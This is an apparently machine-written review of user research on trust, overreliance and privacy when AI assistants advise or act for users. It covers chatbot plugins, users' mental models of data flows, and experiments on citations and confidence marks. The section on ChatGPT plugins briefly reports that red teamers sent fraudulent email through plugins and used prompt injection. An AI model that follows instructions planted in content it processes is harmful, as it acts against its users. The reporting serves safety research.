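# Trust and reliance when AI assistants act for their users: what user research has found

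## What changes when an assistant acts for its user

An AI assistant is a computer system that people ask in ordinary language to do things. Early chatbots only returned text, and the user did the rest. Assistants now also compare products, book hotels, send messages and pay for things. Researchers usually call an assistant an agent once it carries out a task in several steps, using tools, websites or the user's own accounts. Delegation means giving an agent a task and some authority to act on it. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, want to know how users understand these systems, when users trust them, and whether users stop the wrong actions while allowing the right ones.

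Suppose a traveler needs a cabin suitcase by Friday and starts by asking an assistant which models fit the airline's size limit. If the answer is wrong, say because the height leaves out the wheels, the traveler has lost a few minutes and now believes something false, but can still find the mistake by measuring the suitcase in the shop.

Next the traveler asks for one suitcase to buy, and the assistant names a model at $140. The traveler still makes the purchase, but the assistant has done much of the choosing. It doesn't show the twenty suitcases it rejected, and to catch a bad pick, the traveler would have to redo some of the comparison they wanted to skip.

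Then the traveler lets the assistant pay. The mistake about the wheels now costs $140 and possibly a fee at the gate, and it means a trip to the post office. New mistakes also become possible: the assistant may order two suitcases, ship to an old address, or give card details to a shop the traveler would have avoided. It may even buy the right suitcase when the traveler only wanted to know the price, leaving the traveler annoyed about a purchase they never authorized. Delegation regret is a name for this kind of dissatisfaction. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students trying out a general-purpose agent, treats it as a separate question from ordinary errors in the output.

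*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which tasks people would hand to agents, makes a similar distinction between taking advice and delegating a whole task, since a system given the whole task may also plan and carry out actions. It also notes that a person who likes choosing luggage may lose some of that enjoyment even when the agent chooses well.

When an assistant only gives advice, the user can check a recommendation before acting on it. When the assistant acts for the user, that chance disappears unless a designer provides a substitute. The traveler can set a price limit beforehand, or the agent can stop for a confirmation, in which it asks the user to approve an action before taking it. After payment, the user mostly has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

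### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary here comes from older work on autopilots, ships and factory controls. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work in *Trust in Automation* and defined trust as an attitude, namely a person's sense that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, such as accepting the recommended suitcase or letting the payment go ahead.

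Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but it doesn't determine whether they do. Lee and See note that an operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, either because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system they don't trust much. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or explore what it can do. For example, a traveler may think poorly of an assistant's taste in luggage but still let it buy some because the flight leaves tomorrow.

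People can rely on automation too much or too little. When a navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. Writers on AI now mostly say overreliance, which is accepting an assistant's output or action when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting or redoing one that was right. Appropriate reliance is accepting what is right and rejecting what is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues use a definition of overreliance that also covers delegating a task when one shouldn't. This seems important for agents, because it means a user can overrely before the agent has done anything, for example by giving it a credit card and a vague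 instruction.

What would a person base trust on? Lee and See sort the answers under three headings:

- **Performance** is what the system does and how well it has done so far. The last few things the assistant bought arrived on time and fitted.
- **Process** is how the system works, and whether that way of working suits the job. The assistant takes a suitcase's height from the manufacturer's page and doesn't guess it from reviews.
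- **Purpose** is why the designers built the system, and whether the user is using it for that. The developer meant it to find buyers a good suitcase, as opposed to steering them toward whichever shop pays a commission.

According to the research that Lee and See collected, trust tends to be fragile when it rests on only one of a system's track record, process or purpose, and steadier when it rests on several of them. A first-time user of a shopping agent has little to go on for any of the three, because there is no track record yet, the process is mostly hidden, and the user has to rely on what the company says about the purpose.

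A mental model is a person's own picture of how a system works, including the parts they can't see, and it guides how they use the system. If the traveler thinks the assistant looked up today's price in the shop, paying without checking is reasonable. But it is careless if the price came from text the model was trained on a year ago, and the traveler can't tell which source the assistant used.

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and a system's real capabilities, and "specificity" for whether people trust each part of a system separately or the system as a whole. If an agent is excellent at finding dimensions but poor at filling in delivery forms, a user with specific trust would accept the dimensions and check the address carefully. People who are more trusting in general are not always less careful. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on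 a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well a system is doing.

### Counting overreliance

Suppose an assistant makes 100 shopping recommendations, 80 good and 20 bad. The user accepts 76 of the good ones and 14 of the bad ones.

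| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Bad recommendations | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| All | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Overreliance is the share of bad recommendations that the user accepted, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Underreliance is the share of good recommendations that the user rejected, here 4 of 80, or 5%. The overall acceptance rate is 90%, but neither of the other figures can be calculated from it. The acceptance rate would also be 90% if the user accepted all 80 good recommendations and 10 bad ones (50% overreliance), or 70 good ones and all 20 bad ones (100% overreliance).

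This user handled 82 recommendations correctly, accepting 76 good ones and rejecting 6 bad ones. Accepting everything without looking would have got 80 right, so the user's judgment added two correct decisions.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers whose experiments measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. Eight of the 22 reported an agreement rate, which is how often people's decisions matched the AI's. This rate has the same defect as the 90% figure above.

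Percentages from different papers may not be comparable even when they carry the same name. Suppose our user had written down their own choice before seeing each recommendation. For the 20 bad recommendations, they had first picked something better 15 times and the same bad product 5 times. They dropped the better choice 9 times and kept it 6 times. For the 80 good recommendations, they had first picked the same product 40 times and a worse one 40 times, and they gave up 36 of those worse choices. The table is the same as before. But one definition that Raees and Papangelis list counts only the right choices that a person abandoned because of the advice, and divides by all the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at the start. By that definition, the user's overreliance is 9/55, or about 16%, rather than 70%.

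The more complicated version is useful because it separates bad choices that the assistant caused from bad choices that the user would have made anyway. It requires people to decide before they see the advice, and about 90% of the papers in the review had them do so. This works poorly for agents. Someone who delegates the purchase of a suitcase does it to avoid choosing one, so there's no first choice to compare with.

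The arithmetic is harder to apply when the assistant acts, for two more reasons. It works only if somebody knows which recommendations were good. Most of the experiments in the review used tasks with a fixed right answer, but a purchase may not have one, since a suitcase can be light but also ugly and slightly over budget. The arithmetic also gives every error the same weight. Accepting 14 bad recommendations might waste an afternoon of reading, while letting 14 bad purchases through costs the user the price of all 14 items.

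### How ChatGPT's plugins worked

On March 23, 2023, OpenAI took a large public step from advice toward action when it began letting a small group of users try plugins, which connect its chatbot, ChatGPT, to outside services. OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), said that without plugins a language model could draw only on its training data and could only produce text. Twelve companies built the first plugins, including the travel sites Expedia and Kayak, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable and the grocery service Instacart.

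To build a plugin, a developer needed an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The developer wrote a specification of the requests the API would accept, then a short manifest file containing the plugin's name, the specification's location, the login method, a contact address and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. In OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list, the description for people was "Manages your TODOs!" and the one for the model was "An app for managing a user's TODOs".

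At the start of a conversation, the user chose which plugins to switch on. ChatGPT then added the documentation for those plugins to the model's prompt, the text from which the model generates its reply. When a request seemed to fit, the model generated a call to the plugin's API, the service sent back data, and the model used it in its answer. The user didn't see the description in the prompt. The documentation, as quoted by a developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, calls it "invisible to end users". Users therefore had to form their mental models without the text that helped determine whether ChatGPT called Kayak or Expedia.

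The documentation in that thread also required developers to build a confirmation step for POST requests, which send data, such as an order, to a service. OpenAI was stricter with its own web-browsing plugin, which it limited to GET requests, which retrieve pages. The plugin could read a shop's page about a suitcase, but it could not submit forms, including the order form. OpenAI said that this reduced certain safety risks without eliminating them.

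OpenAI expected that plugins might reduce overreliance on ChatGPT, because answers would come with references that users could follow to double-check them. It also expected plugins to make mistakes more serious, because they could take harmful or unintended actions and would carry the model's errors into new areas. OpenAI's red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had already found ways to send fraudulent email through plugins that lacked safeguards, and to carry out prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to the model into the content it processes.

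The hope about references was more of a guess, since a reference helps only a person who opens it and can tell whether it supports the claim. Experimenters have since tested this, and in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) describe earlier results as mixed: access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when the support behind them is weak. Even a good reference can prevent a mistaken purchase only if the user reads it before the agent pays. A traveler who reads it afterward can learn that the suitcase is too tall, but too late to stop the purchase.

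OpenAI's current rules for developers still separate reading from acting. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require each tool to have one label stating whether it only reads and another stating whether its effects may be destructive or irreversible, such as a transaction that can't be undone. The labels don't replace human confirmation of irreversible operations. Most plugins must still send buyers to the seller's own site to pay, though OpenAI's *Product checkout conversion spec* describes a trial with approved partners in which ChatGPT calls a checkout plugin directly.

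Agents do more on their own than plugins did. In 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used websites by clicking and typing in a browser. By December 2026 the company was offering subscribers personal agents named dots, which look for things to do before anyone asks. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that American subscribers also get a feature for completing purchases inside ChatGPT, again with their approval. Users still confirm these actions, but they may no longer be the ones who think of them.

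### What each research method can show

Interviews and think-aloud sessions are the most direct ways to study a person's mental model. In an interview, a researcher asks people what they thought was happening. In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking while they do the task, so the researcher can learn of assumptions that an acceptance rate would not reveal, such as that the agent will ask before it pays.

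The samples are small, though, and researchers often choose participants for variety. *Assistant or Actor?* ran individual sessions with 20 people, selected to differ in their experience of AI and in how much control they liked to keep. All had used ChatGPT, and none had used OpenClaw, the agent in the study. Researchers can use such a group to find out what kinds of reaction exist, but it is a poor guide to how common they are. Even with a random sample, which this wasn't, if half of 20 participants wanted to approve every payment, the true share in the population could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Talking to a researcher may also change how participants behave, since a person who has to explain each click probably clicks more carefully than they would at home.

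A figure like 14/20 is hard to get without an experiment. The experimenter decides which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how many of the wrong ones people accept. Randomly assigning people to different designs also lets the experimenter conclude that the design caused the difference between groups.

The experiments mainly lack realism. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Seven papers used a simulated AI. The tasks included telling birds apart and finding the way through a maze, and about 45% of the studies set tasks that didn't match their participants' expertise. Most measured a single encounter, so they provide little evidence about repeated use. The most serious gap for this subject is that every view of appropriate reliance in the review assumes that the AI advises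 and the human makes the final decision. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes an experiment, not yet carried out, that is closer to delegation. People could work by hand, assign part of a task to the AI, or take it back after inspecting the result. The researchers would record trust ratings alongside those choices and look for where the two diverge.

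Surveys reach many more people and are the natural way to compare groups or track attitudes over the years, but they measure only the trust people report. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and the rating won't show whether they can tell its good advice from its bad. Hypothetical questions about delegation have a further weakness. Someone who says yes to "would you let an assistant buy a suitcase for under $150?" risks nothing by answering, isn't in a hurry, and hasn't just watched the assistant get something wrong.

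Biswas and Lin analyzed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations, one of conversations that users had shared publicly and one from users who had opted in. In 368,644 of these exchanges, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. They used a language model to label each reply as accepting, checking (by asking for a source, for instance) or challenging what the chatbot had said. Users checked or challenged it in 28.7% of these replies.

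In the other 71.3%, the user accepted the answer, which here means only that they carried on without visibly questioning it. This doesn't establish trust, because the user may have looked the answer up in another tab. The records don't include clicks on sources, and Biswas and Lin didn't test whether the answers were right, so overreliance can't be measured from them. The 71.3% is an acceptance rate, like the 90% in the shopping example. Users also often had little to check with, since 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, and 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

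Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged the chatbot more than 70% of the time. These skeptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. All of these records come from people talking to chatbots. An agent's records could also show which purchases the user approved, how quickly, and which ones they returned. But a returned suitcase would not show whether the agent chose badly or the traveler had never wanted the agent to buy one.

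## How people picture a chatbot that books through plugins

Someone who books a hotel through a chatbot gives it a name, travel dates and perhaps a card number, but sees little of where those details go. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people in the United States try two chatbots and draw the route they thought their data took. ChatGPT searched for hotels through a plugin from another company, Expedia (a third-party arrangement). Gemini, which Google renamed from Bard during the study, used Google's own hotel service (a first-party arrangement).

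### How the interviews worked

The participants were 18 to 62 years old and included a construction worker, a writer and an IT manager. All had used chatbots before, mostly to edit documents, get ideas or look things up. Interviews took about an hour, with five people in the lab and sixteen on Zoom.

Each participant had to book a New York hotel for a December trip, once with each chatbot. In pilot sessions, people had typed their own requests, but the answers were inconsistent and some bookings failed, so the researchers handed out prompts they had already tested. Participants used a shared lab account and a sheet of invented personal details.

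The researchers stopped each participant just before the booking was made, because they didn't want to send hotels false reservations and neither chatbot handled the last step reliably. Instead, they showed participants a screenshot of a successful booking confirmation from Gemini. Participants then drew every company or system they thought had taken part, with arrows for the data, and explained the drawing aloud as they made it.

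The prepared prompts made the sessions comparable. The invented details protected participants' privacy, but as in a survey, participants risked nothing by saying what they would do with a real card number.

### The four mental models

Wang and colleagues sorted the drawings by the role people gave the chatbot.

| Model | Route of the data | Held for Gemini | Held for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Player | User, chatbot, parent company | 4 | 0 |
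| Medium | User, chatbot, parent company, plugin | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | User, chatbot and parent company as one, sometimes a plugin | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | User, chatbot, plugin | 9 | 21 |

In the Key Player model, the chatbot does the work and consults its parent company. An 18-year-old student drew Gemini and Google as two servers and made Gemini's larger. A 25-year-old IT worker drew his details going from Gemini to Google and also to a box with a question mark, which he called the "black box". People with this model didn't extend their trust in Google to Gemini. The IT worker thought Google had strict rules for personal data and hoped his details were in Google's database rather than the chatbot's.

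In the Medium model, people see the chatbot as an interface to the company behind it, which makes the booking. A 62-year-old university employee drew Gemini passing her choice to Google, which then shared her information with the hotel. She thought giving a chatbot her card number was the riskiest step, but she was willing to do it because "generally, I trust Google."

People with the Representation model saw Gemini as Google itself. One IT worker left Google out of his drawing because he had already drawn Gemini. These participants trusted the chatbot as much as they trusted the company, which could lead to opposite decisions. A healthcare worker said she probably wouldn't worry about giving Gemini her payment details, since she already knew Google. A student with the same model refused to share payment details, citing years of privacy problems at Google.

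"Agent" here means a go-between, like a travel agent. People with this model drew the chatbot carrying requests to a hotel service and bringing back the answers. With ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew this model, which does not include OpenAI. A developer described his data going from ChatGPT to "Expedia and only Expedia". A link then took him to Expedia's site to finish the booking himself.

### Why ChatGPT worried people less

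Earlier privacy research had generally found that people worry less about first-party services. In this study, 20 of the 21 participants voiced privacy concerns about Gemini and 5 did about ChatGPT. These counts come from the paper's table of participants; a passage in its text gives 14 of 15 for Gemini. Sixteen people were concerned about Gemini only, four about both chatbots, and one about ChatGPT only. If the 17 people who worried about just one chatbot had been equally likely to pick either, a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 1 would occur in about one in 3,600 studies, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference within this group. Wang and colleagues describe the result as higher trust in the third-party arrangement, although their measure was whether people had concerns.

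Participants formed more varied and complicated pictures of Gemini than of ChatGPT, which the researchers attribute to what people could see. In ChatGPT, the Expedia icon showed participants who was doing the search, and most already knew Expedia from booking trips. Gemini also showed an icon, for Google Hotels, but most participants overlooked it or took it for part of Google. The researchers think this opaqueness also made participants more worried.

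A simple mental model can't be the whole reason people worried less about ChatGPT than about Gemini. If it were, the nine people who held the Agent model for both chatbots should have been about equally worried about both, but the paper's table shows that eight of them had concerns about Gemini and three had concerns about ChatGPT. The mental model may still contribute something, because the gap was wider among the other twelve people, where all twelve had concerns about Gemini and two had concerns about ChatGPT.

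Google's reputation probably also contributed. A 57-year-old writer assumed that Google stores people's data and uses it "to sell us more stuff", and a consultant said that Google "obviously collects all of your data anyway". OpenAI's reputation is unlikely to have hurt ChatGPT in the same way, because nobody included OpenAI in their drawing. But the university employee and the healthcare worker, who both spoke of trusting or knowing Google, also had concerns about Gemini. The study compared only one pair of arrangements, so it can't separate the effect of having two companies from the effect of these particular companies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try plugins with different reputations.

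The bookings also ended differently: Gemini showed participants a confirmation, as though it had taken their details and bought the room, while ChatGPT gave them a link to pay on Expedia, a familiar site. Six participants, all among those with no concerns about ChatGPT, said a privacy notice wasn't essential there because it hadn't asked them for sensitive information during the booking. The paper reports that both chatbots would ask for names and card details when prompted to book, but that the requests varied between participants. So some people may have worried less about ChatGPT because they had given it less personal information.

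People may have been warier of one assistant partly because it appeared to act, while the other only gave advice. This seems at least as good an explanation as the icon. The interviewer's script may have added to the effect, since it described Bard as "still in the testing phase" and included no such remark about ChatGPT. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the same chatbot either complete the booking or provide a link, with a well-known partner for some participants and an unknown one for others.

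### Where the details really went

Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate. For ChatGPT, the drawings were right about Expedia. WebInTravel's *Expedia collaborates with OpenAI to create ChatGPT travel plugin* describes the plugin sending people to Expedia to finalize the purchase, and Skift (2023), a travel-industry news site, found that ChatGPT's travel plugins returned booking links. But everything a person typed into the chat went to OpenAI before any of it reached Expedia. Someone who trusts Expedia with a card number and thinks ChatGPT only passes messages along might type the number into the chat without considering that OpenAI would receive it.

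Many of the drawings of Gemini showed a booking that Gemini couldn't make. In May 2024, Google's help page listed booking a flight or hotel among the things Gemini could not do through its extensions, Google's name for plugins. Wang and colleagues describe Gemini as booking directly, but they also verified that the confirmation in their screenshot hadn't triggered a real request. The interviewer nevertheless told participants that Bard successfully booked a hotel "most of the time", which encouraged the belief that Gemini had completed a booking. Outside the lab, a traveler who believed such a confirmation could type a card number into the chat and still arrive in New York without a room.

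Participants also had little chance to notice when Gemini shared their information. According to the same help page, most extensions were on by default, and Gemini automatically sent details from the conversation to any extension that could help.

None of the four models includes advertising and analytics companies. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026 and recorded what they sent to outside trackers, the scripts that websites embed to measure visits and target advertising. Chatbots usually give each conversation a title that summarizes the user's question, and many trackers routinely collect page titles. Trackers received these titles on 21 of the sites and the user's exact words on nine. ChatGPT, one of the 21, sent conversation titles to Meta and the user's email address to Google. OpenAI had removed the trackers before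 a follow-up test. Gemini wasn't among the leaking sites, but Bekos and colleagues didn't count data that a company sends to its own domains, so their method could not have detected Google tracking Gemini's users.

Today's assistants share more data than the participants' drawings show. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an app connected to ChatGPT may receive relevant parts of the conversation, the user's IP address and approximate location, and relevant memories, which ChatGPT has kept from earlier conversations. A hotel app could receive something the user told ChatGPT months before the trip. Every drawing in the study starts with what the person typed during the booking, so none shows information from earlier conversations reaching an app.

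Some of the wrong beliefs are fairly harmless. The IT worker thought Google's strict rules didn't cover Gemini, though Google's general privacy policy does. He might miss out on a useful service, but he wouldn't expose anything. The writer who expected Google to use her data for advertising would also err toward caution. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026, Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads.

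The Representation model could be more harmful when someone wants to delete their data. A person who thinks of Gemini and Google as one thing may expect one deletion to cover both. Google warns that deleting Gemini activity doesn't delete data saved by its other services or outside apps. Once human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

### Notices and controls that participants wanted

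Every participant wanted a privacy notice in Gemini. Most wanted a short message, before the chatbot began collecting booking details, about how it would use them. Others preferred ongoing notices. The developer asked for a bar across the top of the screen whenever the chatbot was collecting data, and the writer suggested a reminder every few months. About half of the participants stressed that a notice should ask for consent.

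Many people wanted to choose privacy settings before using the chatbot, while others wanted control at the moment of booking or after sharing something sensitive. One participant wanted data to be deleted automatically once the task was over. Another wanted a single place to see which companies had his data, cut off their access and delete what they held. These preferences weren't strongly linked to people's mental models, so a designer probably couldn't choose the right notice for a user by working out which of the four models they held.

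OpenAI has since adopted something close to the most popular request. According to its *Introducing apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT asks users to connect an app on first use and tells them what data may be shared. OpenAI is further from offering a single place to manage everything. Disconnecting an app leaves old chats and memories in place, deleting a chat doesn't disconnect the app, and the app's provider handles the data it received under its own policy.

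### Agents with accounts and browsers

A hotel plugin receives a request and returns some options, while an agent that works in a browser can read whatever is on the page and may be logged in as the user. In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China, 14 of them men, who had used such agents, including OpenAI's Operator. The group was unusually technical (eleven had a master's degree or a doctorate), but many had no clear idea of what the agents collected or shared. Their distrust came from news stories, their own experience and the company's reputation, which gives some support to the idea that reputation explains the hotel study's results.

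These users mainly worried about screenshots and what a company might later do with them. Screenshots are a real risk, but they make it easy to assume that the agent sees only what the user sees. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent reading a page's code can also pick up sensitive information that isn't shown on the screen. Google gives a similar warning about Gemini in Chrome. A user who checks a page for private details before starting the agent could therefore miss some of them.

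Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed believed that agents could collect company files stored on their laptops. The researchers count this belief as a mistake, but whether it is wrong now depends on the product. Gemini's Mac app, for example, can edit files in folders that the user connects to it. A person who correctly understands one agent can therefore be wrong about another.

Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use agents, almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of the agent's behavior as partial or nonexistent. They often looked at the results to work out what it had done. That can be enough for code that hasn't been run yet, but checking afterward can't stop a chatbot from sending a card number to the wrong company.

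*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) reports a different picture among users of OpenClaw, an agent that people install and configure themselves. They described the risk in terms of which files, passwords and networks the agent could reach, and they set those limits when they installed it. One user ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Limiting access in this way is a sensible precaution even if the user can't trace where each piece of data goes.

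People can understand what access they are giving when a screen states it clearly. *OAuthHub* (2026) tested the permission screens that ask users to let one service access their account on another. For three apps, 91% to 97% of participants understood that approving would give the app full access to the personal data in question. A similar screen could correct the Agent model's omission by naming both the chatbot's company and the hotel service. Showing everything that happens to the data afterward would be harder.

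Some people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) thought that a chatbot remembers them by training on their conversations, and that those conversations might then surface in its answers to strangers. ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and for training on conversations. A user who thinks memory and training are the same thing could turn off memory and leave training on.

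## Researching a purchase with a chatbot

A shopper who uses a chatbot only for advice can still check that advice before buying. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested how well people catch mistakes at this stage by having them research cars with either a language model or an ordinary search engine.

### Choosing between two SUVs

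Participants imagined running a city delivery business that needed roomy, easy-to-park cars. In each task, they saw two SUVs, such as the Kia Sportage and the Toyota RAV4, and had to pick the one with the higher ratio of cargo space to length, with the back seats folded down. The researchers chose this ratio so that every task had a right answer.

Ninety Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, did five tasks each. The researchers randomly gave each person either a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned links, or a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which returned a written answer without sources and treated each question as new. The first four tasks were easy for GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the 2020 Toyota 4Runner for the fifth because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. GPT-3.5 often gave the cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier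 of the two cars look smaller.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, four easy tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choices, 4Runner task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

With the language model, people took about half the time and chose just as well, as long as the model was right. When it was wrong, they nearly always made the wrong choice too. Of the 51 people using it, 30 asked one question about the 4Runner before choosing. Twenty-three of them got a wrong answer, mostly after pasting in the task's question, and seven got a right one, mostly after rewording it. Ten people asked twice, and four of them got a wrong answer. The remaining 11 asked four or more questions and got only right answers.

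Everyone in the language-model group chose the car that the model's answer favored, including the 27 people who received a wrong answer, so overreliance on this task was 100%. The 11 people who asked more questions presumably asked for one measurement at a time, which protected them, but there is no sign that they suspected anything. Nobody who got a wrong answer went back to question it. Participants also rated the two tools about equally reliable, although more than half of the language-model group had just received a wrong answer.

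Participants earned nothing extra for choosing correctly and did not have to use the car they chose, so a real buyer would probably spend longer researching. Spatharioti and colleagues accept that incentives could change the amount of overreliance, but expect the differences between their experimental groups to remain.

The researchers chose the question because the chatbot got it wrong, so the 47% doesn't estimate how often chatbots mislead shoppers. They also ran the experiment in spring 2023 with GPT-3.5, which is now out of date and had no access to the web. When Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) looked for difficult questions for *The Decision to Verify*, a study of when people check a chatbot's answers, they found that current models could answer most of the questions that an earlier collection had marked as failures. People probably still respond to wrong answers as they did in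 the experiment.

In a larger comparison that used ChatGPT itself, NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making* had 1,503 Americans pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks, with either ChatGPT or Google as their main tool. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, the ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and made choices that were no worse. If errors are rare enough, taking the first answer may be a sensible way to buy a phone case. It is harder to defend for a car, because saving two minutes matters very little compared with the price.

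The first answer can also be somewhat arbitrary. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,536 answers to product questions and found that the recommended products often changed when a request was repeated. ChatGPT still expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews, Google's summaries in search results. Someone who asks only once sees one confident recommendation and can't tell that asking again might have produced a different one.

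### Marking doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people double-check the tool's answers. A language model calculates a probability for each small piece of text it writes. The tool marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Some participants saw only the red marks, some also saw green marks on the more probable numbers, and some saw plain text. The researchers had to use GPT-3, an even older model, because OpenAI didn't provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5.

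On the hard task, 26% of the people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green marks. The marks helped mainly by prompting people to ask a second question. Among people who saw marks and opened with a full comparison of the two cars, 24 people asked 5 useful follow-ups when the first answer was right, and 31 people asked 15 when it was likely to be wrong. Of the 19 people who opened the same way without marks, only 2 followed up on either task.

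More than 40% of the people who saw marks still chose the wrong car, even though the test's setup made the marks more likely to help. The researchers had given the model the true measurements for everything except the first question of the hard task, so the doubtful number was likely to appear in red, and asking again was likely to produce the right one. A real assistant may assign a high probability to a wrong number, and may repeat it when asked again. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities don't necessarily reflect correctness.

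Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, asked a representative sample of 4,927 American adults to rate answers taken from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Highlighting that showed the AI's confidence made people trust the answers less and less willing to share them, whether the confidence was high or low.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Li and Aral measured trust in a finished answer, while the SUV experiment measured choices made with a tool that people could question again. Lower trust is useful if people distrust the numbers that are wrong and can easily recheck them. General unease about the whole answer could just as easily lead someone to reject good advice.

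### Whether sources help

When OpenAI launched plugins in 2023, it hoped references would reduce overreliance. Experiments since then suggest that references reassure people much more consistently than they prompt them to check the answers.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own to a system running on ChatGPT-4 in March 2024 and rate each answer. Answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links that a web search had found for that answer, while others saw random links taken from someone else's question. Participants trusted answers with relevant citations most, but they also trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none. Five citations did not raise trust more than one did.

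Participants could check a citation by hovering over it to see its web address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues think that doubt leads people to check, but this is a correlation, so checking could have caused the doubt instead. Li and Aral also found that reference links raised trust, and that broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones.

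*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people accepted wrong answers, which neither of those experiments did. Its results are more favorable to OpenAI's hope. The researchers gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a prepared response from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers had prepared the material in the summer of 2024, using GPT-4o for the explanations and Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the sources.

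| What Theta's answer included | Accepted when wrong (overreliance) | Rejected when right (underreliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Sources alone reduced both kinds of error. The links were real and relevant, unlike Ding's random ones, and participants opened at least one for about a quarter of the answers that had them. Forty-five people wrote that they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted it. Even so, people who were shown sources accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers was probably higher than it would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong unaided. Some participants may have agreed with Theta because they had the same mistaken hunch.

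An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right, and it offset most of the benefit of sources. Adding one to an answer with sources lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when Theta was wrong and raised it by 6.5 when Theta was right. On these figures, explanations lead to more right decisions overall if the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time, as a useful assistant should be, so designers still have reason to include them. For an expensive product, though, a designer might reasonably leave the explanation out, accepting a few more needless searches to prevent one bad purchase.

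Explanations could also reveal an error. One wrong answer said that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. Participants were less likely to accept those answers, so people evidently read explanations at least some of the time.

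### Warmth and the decision to check

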